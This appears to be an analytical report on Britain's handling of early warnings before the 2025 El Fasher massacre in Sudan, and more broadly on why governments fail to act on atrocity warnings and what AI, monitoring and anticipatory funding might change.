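
### Did Britain choose the least ambitious option?

In October 2024 British officials prepared an internal paper on protecting civilians in Sudan. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), Britain's aid watchdog, summarises its four options in ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*:

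- set up an international protection mechanism
- support protection work led by local people
- support accountability and talks with armed groups
- provide more protection through humanitarian aid

Britain took the fourth option, which ICAI calls the least ambitious. It gave the International Committee of the Red Cross an extra £10 million for protection and other work, and paid for some protection and mediation by two other organisations. Foreign Office staff told ICAI that they saw the value of local protection work but that the overstretched Sudan team could not take on such a complex programme. Ferguson blames the absence of a strategy, and resistance within the Sudan team to the idea of atrocity prevention, more than a lack of resources.

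In its response, *Independent Commission for Aid Impact's review of UK aid to Sudan* (2025), the UK government did not accept that it had taken the least ambitious approach. It pointed out that it had led efforts to create the UN Fact-Finding Mission and was funding work to verify attacks. These efforts help to establish what happened, but they could not have protected people during the siege. The government did agree that its protection work could go further, and ICAI later found that Britain had begun to pursue more of the 2024 options.

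It is unclear who made the decision. Jenny Chapman, the minister for development and Africa, told MPs that she did not believe ministers had ever rejected the most ambitious option put to them. She has been responsible for Africa only since September 2025, so she has no first-hand knowledge of the 2024 decision. Her statement and ICAI's finding could both be true if officials narrowed the options before ministers saw them.

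### 2025: Zamzam and the last warning

In January 2025 David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, visited Chad. Raymond says Lammy's staff phoned him because they could not reach the White House and wanted other American contacts. He put them in touch with the State Department and told them that Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher, was in urgent danger. Early in February the RSF burned part of the camp.

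In April the RSF attacked Zamzam for three days and killed more than 1,000 civilians, 319 of them by summary execution, according to UN findings reported in *Sudan war* (Johnson, 2025). On 15 April, days after the attack began, Lammy co-hosted an international conference on Sudan in London. Raymond says he knows of no British statement about the assault on Zamzam. But the UN human rights office warned the day before the conference that the attacks increased the risk of ethnic violence.

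The conference ended without an agreed communiqué. Kate Foster, the Foreign Office's Africa director, told MPs that she had not expected one. In the International Development Committee's *The situation in Sudan* (2025), she argued that the conference might still have helped the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the UAE agree a joint statement that September. The UAE was one of the countries leading peace efforts while Raymond and others accused it of arming one side.

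More chances to prepare passed that autumn. On 1 September the committee's chair, Sarah Champion, wrote to Lammy that the World Food Programme had been unable to deliver food to El Fasher for more than a year (International Development Committee, *The Humanitarian Situation in Sudan* (2025)). On 26 September the lab told Britain's UN mission that the city was about to fall, having seen vehicles in position to breach the last minefield. It drafted a message for the British officer to send to London, urging the government to prepare for a genocidal massacre. Raymond believes, but does not know, that the officer sent it.

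He says Foreign Office staff told the lab in 2024 to warn only once that the city was falling, and only when it was sure. Ferguson's evidence supports this. She described officials saying, in effect, "Don't cry wolf", and objected that protecting people means repeatedly trying to give them more time, and that it is too late to start when a city falls.

The UN human rights office reported that at least 53 civilians were killed between 5 and 8 October, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025). El Fasher fell 18 days later, on 26 October.

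### Relations with the UAE

Raymond's most serious accusation is that successive British governments put their relationship with the UAE above preventing the massacre. He says officials told him the pressure from the UAE was significant but never said what it was. He also points to the UAE's close security ties with the United States and Britain, including a major defence partnership it agreed with the United States in 2024.

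ICAI's findings partly support this claim. Foreign Office staff told it that their approach to countries such as the UAE had to take account of trade, regional security cooperation and other interests. ICAI concluded that these interests had constrained Britain's political stance. Its findings don't establish that the UAE made threats, or that ministers knowingly accepted a massacre to avoid a quarrel.

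Chapman told MPs that Raymond's explanation did not match her experience. She said about a dozen countries were interfering in Sudan, and that publicly accusing one of them could end Britain's influence over that country. She said British ministers raise arms supplies in every conversation with the UAE. She acknowledged that some British equipment sold to the UAE, including vehicle engines, had reached Sudan, but disputed reports about how fighters had used it.

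The next day, a member of the House of Lords asked her what Britain had done in response to Raymond's intelligence. She replied that she disagreed with Raymond that ministers had chosen the least ambitious option. That criticism had come from ICAI and Ferguson, so she largely left Raymond's claim about the UAE unanswered.

Foster had been more direct two days after the city fell. She called El Fasher a risk "that has been coming over an extended period of time" and said officials had developed options but could not get them through bodies such as the Security Council. She said no when asked whether Britain was doing enough to protect civilians.

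In December 2025, Britain imposed sanctions in response to the atrocities, and it announced sanctions on military commanders the following November. In June 2026, Chapman said Britain was also acting much more vigorously over El Obeid, another threatened city, because people had seen fighters film their crimes in El Fasher. By her account, footage of the massacre changed policy more than two years of warnings had.

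### How many people died

The UN human rights office interviewed more than 140 victims and witnesses and counted over 6,000 people killed in the first three days of the assault. At least 4,400 died in the city and more than 1,600 while fleeing. *War crimes committed in Sudan's El-Fasher* quotes the office as saying that the full toll was "undoubtedly significantly higher". Raymond's testimony also cites the figure of over 6,000, but for a period of six days.

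The lab estimates that as many as 60,000 people may have died in October and November, not counting deaths from hunger or disease. The UN's figure is compatible with this because it is a minimum and covers only three days. But the UN's figure is easier to assess, because Raymond lists the kinds of evidence behind the 60,000 without explaining how the lab combined them.

Other evidence suggests that the UN's minimum is far too low, but it doesn't confirm the lab's estimate. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's worldwide count of deaths from one-sided violence rose by more than 60,000 in 2025, mainly because of El Fasher, but Uppsala may have used some of the same sources as the lab. The MP Monica Harding heard on the Chadian border that aid workers had expected 90,000 people to arrive after the city fell, but that only 45,000 did. Many of the missing 45,000 may be dead, but others may be in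 detention, in hiding or in other towns, and the forecast could have been wrong.

### What investigators concluded about the crimes

The UN human rights office found war crimes and possible crimes against humanity. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026), a separate body, found "hallmarks of genocide" against the Zaghawa and Fur. It concluded that the RSF had committed at least three of the acts that can constitute genocide: killing members of a group, causing them serious harm, and imposing conditions meant to destroy the group.

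The investigators could not enter El Fasher and relied partly on more than 320 interviews. They wrote that the RSF's conduct and inferred intent "present indications pointing to genocide", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026). One investigator, Mona Rishmawi, went further, saying the evidence "leaves only one reasonable inference", that the RSF intended to destroy these communities at least in part. Her wording resembles the test the International Court of Justice applies when it infers genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct.

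The third act is especially important for early warning. The mission found that the siege itself had imposed destructive conditions on the Zaghawa and Fur for 18 months, so part of the suspected genocide was already visible while governments were discussing how to prevent one.

Amnesty International concluded in July 2026 that the RSF had committed ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, including extermination and persecution. It interviewed 247 people and analysed 89 videos and satellite images, according to allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026). Amnesty was still investigating whether the crimes amounted to genocide. The British government says that only a competent court should decide that, but that the government can act without such a ruling.

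### What more advanced AI could have changed

Better software would have helped most where people lacked information or staff time. Nobody can test what it would have achieved, so the last column is a judgement.

| Date | The problem | What more advanced AI might have added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Council members had a specific warning but sent no force | Very little |
| November 2023 | Nobody knew when the assault would come | A better estimate of the date |
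| May 2024 | The UAE's role was in dispute | Faster matching of weapons, flights and companies in public records |
| October 2024 | The British team for Sudan was overstretched | Time saved on drafting and routine checks |
| January–April 2025 | Officials had a warning about Zamzam | Very little |
| September 2025 | The lab urged governments to plan for the fall of the city | Estimates of how many people would flee, and where |
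| After October 2025 | Thousands of people were missing | Matching of names across interviews, videos and lists |

The most important thing analysts didn't know before the massacre was when El Fasher would fall. An analyst who had warned every month from November 2023 that the city would fall within a month would have been wrong 23 times before being right. A model that combined vehicle movements, supplies and phone data might have raised fewer false alarms. But more notice would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In July 2023, human analysts gave the Council four months to deploy troops, and in September 2025 they gave a month's notice.

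In August 2025, the RSF claimed to have opened safe corridors and evacuated more than 800,000 civilians, according to Radio Dabanga's *UN rights chief outraged by RSF attack on El Fasher*. Analysts could already check the claim of safe passage against images of the wall. A language model could have searched shipping records and company registers for evidence on the UAE, and perhaps built a public case without revealing the lab's phone data. That might have made silence harder to justify, though Chapman's argument against naming the UAE was that Britain would lose influence, not that it lacked proof.

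By mid-2024 governments knew which city was in danger, who was besieging it and which groups the RSF was likely to target, but they did not act on that knowledge. Better detection could not have overturned Russia's veto or supplied peacekeepers. More data might even have delayed a decision, since Ferguson says the Foreign Office habitually asks for more evidence in a crisis.

AI could still help establish what happened to the missing, if families and investigators can safely share their records. Radio Dabanga's *El Fasher massacre one year on* (2026) reports that, on the first anniversary of the city's fall, four Sudanese human rights groups were still calling for independent investigations.

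## Whether better information makes governments act

El Fasher is one example of what scholars call the warning-response gap, the failure to act on a warning that was available in time. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) starts from the view, shared by specialists, that prevention has little chance without early warning. Specialists disagree about why so many warnings are not acted on. Better information could help if officials doubt the warnings, but it may change very little if they believe them and have other priorities.

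### Why warnings fail

Many accounts blame government inaction on a lack of political will. The research reviewed in Ledbury's *Preventing Mass Atrocities Through Early Warning* attributes it to competing national interests, risk-averse decision-makers, and bureaucracies that prefer existing policy.

Christoph Meyer, a professor of international politics, wondered whether the ignored warnings had really been so plentiful and so good (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019). *Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) examines warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and compares three governments (the United States, Britain and Germany) and three international organisations. It argues that a warning's success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between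 the person warning and the person listening. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) distinguishes signs of danger from actual warnings.

All four of those conflicts turned violent, so they offer little evidence of how often officials hear equally confident warnings about wars that never happen. An official who dismissed the warning about Rwanda may have been in the habit of dismissing such warnings, and usually right to do so.

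Chiara De Franco treats warning as persuasion in an essay for *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), a collection from the Holocaust Museum. Persuasive warnings name a specific danger and explain why it matters to the recipient. Analysts often hold back because a bold claim could damage their careers, or because their organisation discourages the word "genocide" out of legal caution. Officials handling several current crises may also find an early warning too early to be useful. De Franco found that none of the organisations she studied had adequate arrangements for analysts and decision-makers to meet regularly and build trust.

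Clionadh Raleigh, who founded ACLED, doubts in the same collection that more accurate forecasts would lead to more prevention. She argues that people already know where today's conflicts are, and that this makes little difference to whether anyone responds. Organisations mostly use warnings to prepare for violence, so they need local details such as which groups are active and whether roads will stay open. This is a strong objection to expecting forecasts to change foreign policy, but a weaker one to forecasting itself, because an aid agency can move food into a district without a change in government policy.

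Governments can also produce information to suit a policy they have already chosen. During Nigeria's civil war of 1967–70, Britain sent a team to assess conditions in the Igbo region. According to Victor Okorie, a Nigerian researcher, the team instead stayed in Lagos and wrote a report that justified the Nigerian government's blockade.

### A simple rule for when to act

A government that weighed costs against benefits would act when:

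p × e × H > C

Here p is the probability of mass killing if nobody acts, e is the chance that acting prevents it, H is the value of averting the harm, and C is the burden of acting, which includes money, danger to the government's staff and soldiers, and damage to its relations with other states.

Suppose a country has a 5 percent risk of a mass killing, about the average for the Early Warning Project's top 30. Suppose also that a mass killing there would kill 10,000 people, and that a foreign government would pay $1 million to save each of them. H is then $10 billion.

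| Action | Cost | Chance it works | Expected benefit at 5% risk | Risk at which benefit equals cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | $20 million | 10% | $50 million | 2% |
| Peacekeeping brigade | $500 million | 50% | $250 million | 10% |

Mediation, unlike the brigade, is worth paying for. Although only one such effort in 200 would prevent a mass killing, the cost would average $400,000 per life saved. If one of 20 countries showed clear signs of an imminent attack and the other 19 each carried the same 5 percent risk, an official who waited until killing was more likely than not would reject mediation in all 19, even though it would be worthwhile there.

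### What AI could change in the calculation

**Probability.** If a monitoring program detects a first major rebel attack and the estimated risk rises from 5 to 21 percent, the brigade's expected benefit rises to $1.05 billion, well above its cost. Better information can also lower an estimate and free staff to work on another country.

**Timing.** A brigade that needs three months to deploy has almost no chance of preventing a massacre next week. An earlier warning raises e if somebody uses the extra time. It also raises H when an attack is already under way, because more of the victims are still alive.

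**Credibility.** Officials act on the probability they believe, which may be lower than the forecast. If an official gives the 21 percent forecast a weight of 30 percent and the ordinary rate of 1.4 percent a weight of 70 percent, their own estimate is 7.3 percent, which is too low to justify the brigade. A published record of past forecasts could increase officials' trust in new ones, while software that produced hundreds of fluent but unreliable warnings would reduce it.

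AI has much less effect on the other terms. At most, it might make an operation somewhat cheaper. If the government would pay only $100,000 per life, H falls to $1 billion, and the brigade's expected benefit would only equal its cost even if a massacre were certain. If a veto or a hostile host government rules out every useful action, e is zero and the forecast makes no difference.

The International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. Better information could therefore make it harder for governments to plead ignorance. In 2005 UN members also accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from atrocity crimes. Ledbury describes a dispute over its influence. Supporters such as Gareth Evans and Ramesh Thakur believe it guides what states do, while Aidan Hehir calls it a "hollow norm" because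 it adds no consequences for breaking existing human rights law.

### How people respond to large numbers

Officials may not value lives in proportion to their number, although the rule assumes they do. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes three obstacles.

People feel strongly about one life in danger, but each additional life adds less to their concern, an effect called **psychic numbing**. If concern grew with the logarithm of the number of victims, for example, a massacre of 10,000 people would cause only a third more concern than one of 1,000. Slovic argues that concern should rise at least in proportion to the number of victims, and even faster when a killing threatens a whole people with extinction. In some experiments, concern falls as the number of victims grows.

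**Pseudoinefficacy.** Helping one person feels less satisfying when people are reminded of others they can't help, so some give up altogether.

When two goals conflict, decision-makers tend to choose the one that is easier to defend, even if it isn't the more important one. Slovic thinks this tendency, called the prominence effect, helps explain why national security usually prevails over saving foreign lives. He cites Barack Obama, who acknowledged America's humanitarian interests in Syria after some 80,000 deaths there but said his "bottom line" had to be American security.

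Most of the evidence for numbing comes from laboratory experiments, and officials have advisers and procedures that the volunteers in those experiments lack. Still, if Slovic is right, a more precise estimate of the number of people in danger may do little to persuade a minister to act. He recommends that people at risk tell their own stories when it is safe, so that outsiders don't think of them as statistics.

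### Does watching armed groups restrain them?

Monitoring could save lives without government action if attackers held back because they knew they were being watched. Amnesty International tried this in 2007 with Eyes on Darfur, a website that let the public watch 12 threatened villages by satellite. An Amnesty analyst said its "real purpose" was deterrence, according to Brookings' *Satellite imagery augments power and responsibility of human rights groups*.

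Amnesty International found that Janjaweed militias and Sudanese government forces attacked four of the 12 villages between January 2008 and March 2009. So watching did not reliably protect a village, but we can't tell from this count whether it reduced the danger. If similar unwatched villages had a 50 percent chance of attack in that period and watching had no effect, we would expect six of the 12 to be attacked, but chance alone would produce four or fewer about 19 percent of the time.

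Grant Gordon, a political scientist, designed a dissertation project to test whether monitoring deters violence. ACLS's *Monitoring Conflict to Deter Violence* says the project covers global trends in how monitoring affects combatants, the effect of the Darfur satellite project on violence, and the decisions of individual members of the Congolese army. The Darfur part is the most direct test, but it is difficult. Amnesty chose villages that were in danger, so comparing them with average villages would make monitoring look harmful. A fair test needs unwatched villages with similar risks and a record of attacks on both groups before and after the website opened. It also has to count attacks nearby, since a militia that avoids a watched village may attack a neighboring one instead.

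The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney co-founded, was far more ambitious. From December 2010 it used frequent satellite images to watch the border between Sudan and what became South Sudan. It aimed to deter attacks and push governments to respond. A team at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative analyzed the images for the first 18 months. Members of that team, including Nathaniel Raymond, who now directs the Yale lab, later assessed the results.

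Raymond, Davies and colleagues report in *While We Watched* (2013) that the Satellite Sentinel Project succeeded at detection. It collected evidence of apparent mass graves in Kadugli while killings there were reportedly continuing, and it spotted Sudanese forces moving to attack civilian areas in Blue Nile. The International Criminal Court, the US Congress and UN agencies used its reports. But the researchers found no evidence that the project had changed the behaviour of armed groups or governments as intended.

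Raymond and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak effect on governments. The advocacy group that published the reports was also campaigning against Sudan's leaders, which made the analysis look biased. Governments also had their own intelligence, which the team couldn't see and which might have contradicted its findings. The assessment is weakened by being written by former staff, covering only one conflict, and lacking a comparison with a similar border that satellites didn't monitor. It is still more persuasive than a favourable review from them would have been, because they had reason to report success.

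Monitoring can also cause harm. Most of the project's volunteer analysts were Harvard undergraduates, though professionals supported them. Brookings points out that if the analysts had misjudged the direction of an attack, a public warning could have sent people fleeing into it. *Examining the applicability of hard data protection law on demographically identifiable information* cites a report that hostile groups hacked the Harvard team's work and used it to target their enemies.

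### Naming and shaming

Research on the effects of publicizing abuses has produced mixed results. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that, after public criticism, governments often reduced some abuses but continued or increased others. Matthew Krain's *J'accuse!* (2012) looked only at genocides and politicides under way between 1976 and 2008. It found that killing became less severe after criticism by Amnesty International, Western media and the UN Commission on Human Rights.

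The two studies measure different outcomes, so both may be right. A government might stop a massacre that attracts attention and continue to torture prisoners out of sight. Both studies also have the problem that critics choose their targets. If critics publicize killing that is getting worse, the publicity will seem to make it worse, and if they publicize killing at its peak, the publicity will seem to help even though the killing would have declined anyway.

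*Media influence on humanitarian interventions* concludes that news coverage and aid groups' advocacy had little effect on the Myanmar military's campaign against the Rohingya, which became much more severe after international pressure grew. The pressure may not have made the violence worse. The generals may have planned to escalate anyway, or expected that no action would follow the pressure.

### Can public pressure change the cost of doing nothing?

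In a democracy, voters can punish a minister for failing to act. A single picture can move people to give money. Slovic and colleagues' *Iconic photographs and the ebb and flow of empathic response to humanitarian disasters* (2017) examined donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees after newspapers published the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a small boy who had drowned. Average daily donations in the following week were 55 times those of the week before. The surge largely faded within weeks, although the war continued.

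It is much harder to show that such a picture changes a government's policy. Donors can give a few dollars immediately, while a government has to agree on a plan, find money and persuade other states. Still, Britain's stronger response over El Obeid suggests that footage can influence policy.

AI could help campaigners keep attention on a crisis after images of it have left the news. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An advocacy group with two staff could use such a system to answer thousands of people's questions about a distant war and explain what they could ask their representatives to do.

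A government that is killing civilians could use the same system to argue that the victims were terrorists or that intervention would fail. It may also have an easier task, because it benefits even if people stay undecided. The experiment did not test what happens when both sides use the system to persuade people. Citizens who are persuaded would also still have to convince their own governments to act.

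### Who is left to receive a warning

De Franco finds that the people who warn most effectively are often senior officials who know whom to contact and when. Governments have recently cut many of the institutions where such people work.

The US State Department closed its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which had coordinated much of the government's work on preventing atrocities, in a 2025 reorganisation. The US Agency for International Development, which paid for peacebuilding and humanitarian aid in many countries at risk, stopped operating as a separate agency in July 2025. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about 15 percent smaller than the 2025 budget and includes nearly a fifth fewer posts.

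These cuts affect several terms of the decision rule. With fewer diplomats and less aid, a government has fewer cheap ways to intervene, and those that remain are less likely to work. It may also trust a warning less if the official who knew the source has left.

Language models could make up for some of the lost staff time by summarising reports and drafting briefings, which would help overstretched teams like Britain's Sudan team. But a model would be a poor substitute for a diplomat whom both sides of a conflict trust, or an official who can get a minister on the phone.

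AI could also help monitor wars that get little attention. *Toward the remote monitoring of armed conflicts* (Sticher, Wegner and Pfeifle, 2023) notes that analysts who study satellite images by eye mostly cover conflicts that already have international attention. At the time of the review, humanitarian and peacekeeping organisations had tried automatic monitoring only in a few pilot projects. The findings would still need to reach staff who have time to read them.

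### Agreeing on the response in advance

Another way to close the gap is to decide what to do before the warning arrives. Aid agencies already do this for floods. In Bangladesh in July 2020, a forecast of high river levels triggered the release of money the UN had set aside, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that households that received the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

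The same arrangement is harder to use against mass killing because a government, unlike a river, can act to avoid the trigger. If it knew how many reported attacks would release funds, it could restrict reporting to stay below that number. If the trigger were a 5 percent risk, 19 of 20 responses would also be followed by a year without mass killing. Preset action therefore suits cheap and harmless steps, such as storing medical supplies, sending a mediator or paying for local radio.

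*Can Emerging Technologies Lead a Revival of Conflict Early Warning/Early Action?* (Panic, 2022) describes a simple system that the UN peacekeeping mission in Mali tried for tracking responses to warnings. Authorised staff reported signs of danger by text message or phone, and an app automatically emailed the people responsible to ask for a response, then recorded what they did. This makes warnings harder to overlook and lets managers see who failed to reply, but the records don't show whether a response prevented an attack. The system also depended on the Malian government allowing the mission to stay. The government withdrew its consent, and the mission left at the end of 2023.

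Germany's foreign ministry combined conflict forecasts for the area around Lake Chad with information on where German ministries and their partners were working, so that officials could compare the places at risk with the places where they had some means to act.

Warnings can also go directly to the people in danger. In Syria, the company Hala Systems combined observations of aircraft with social media posts about air strikes, and used machine learning to improve its warnings of the next strike. Panic reports that people had previously searched the posts by hand, which was slow and distressing. A family that hears a warning can take shelter without waiting for the Security Council to act. A false alarm means perhaps an hour in a basement, so even a modest chance of a strike can justify taking shelter. The same approach helps little in a besieged city if every road out is closed.

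### When prevention works

Studies of failed warnings can make prevention look hopeless, because few researchers study massacres that never happened. *Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* (Jentleson 1999) avoids this by examining both successes and failures of preventive diplomacy in ten cases after the Cold War. In one case, the UN sent peacekeepers to Macedonia in the early 1990s, before any war had begun there, while fighting continued elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia. Macedonia avoided war throughout the mission, which ended in 1999 after China vetoed its renewal. An armed rebellion began two years later.

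The sequence suggests that the peacekeepers helped but doesn't prove it. Macedonia's politicians also made compromises, and the war in neighbouring Kosovo changed conditions in the region just as the UN force was leaving.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of action work. Research by Krain, cited in *Media influence on humanitarian interventions*, found that military intervention slowed genocide only when it directly challenged the perpetrators; impartial forces did not slow it. The same article warns that intervention may lead perpetrators to kill faster before they lose the chance. Others whom Ledbury reviews prefer mediation, targeted sanctions or small military operations. A government deciding how to respond to a forecast therefore has to estimate e from thin evidence, and a more accurate p won't improve that estimate.

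Mass killings are rare, so it is hard to show that prevention worked, even with good records. Suppose governments intervened in 20 countries, each with a 5 percent risk of mass killing that year, and no mass killings followed. Without any intervention, there would still be a 36 percent chance of that result. Even if intervention always worked, it would take 59 such cases before the probability of seeing no mass killings by luck fell below 5 percent. A minister who spends money on prevention may therefore never be able to show voters what it achieved.
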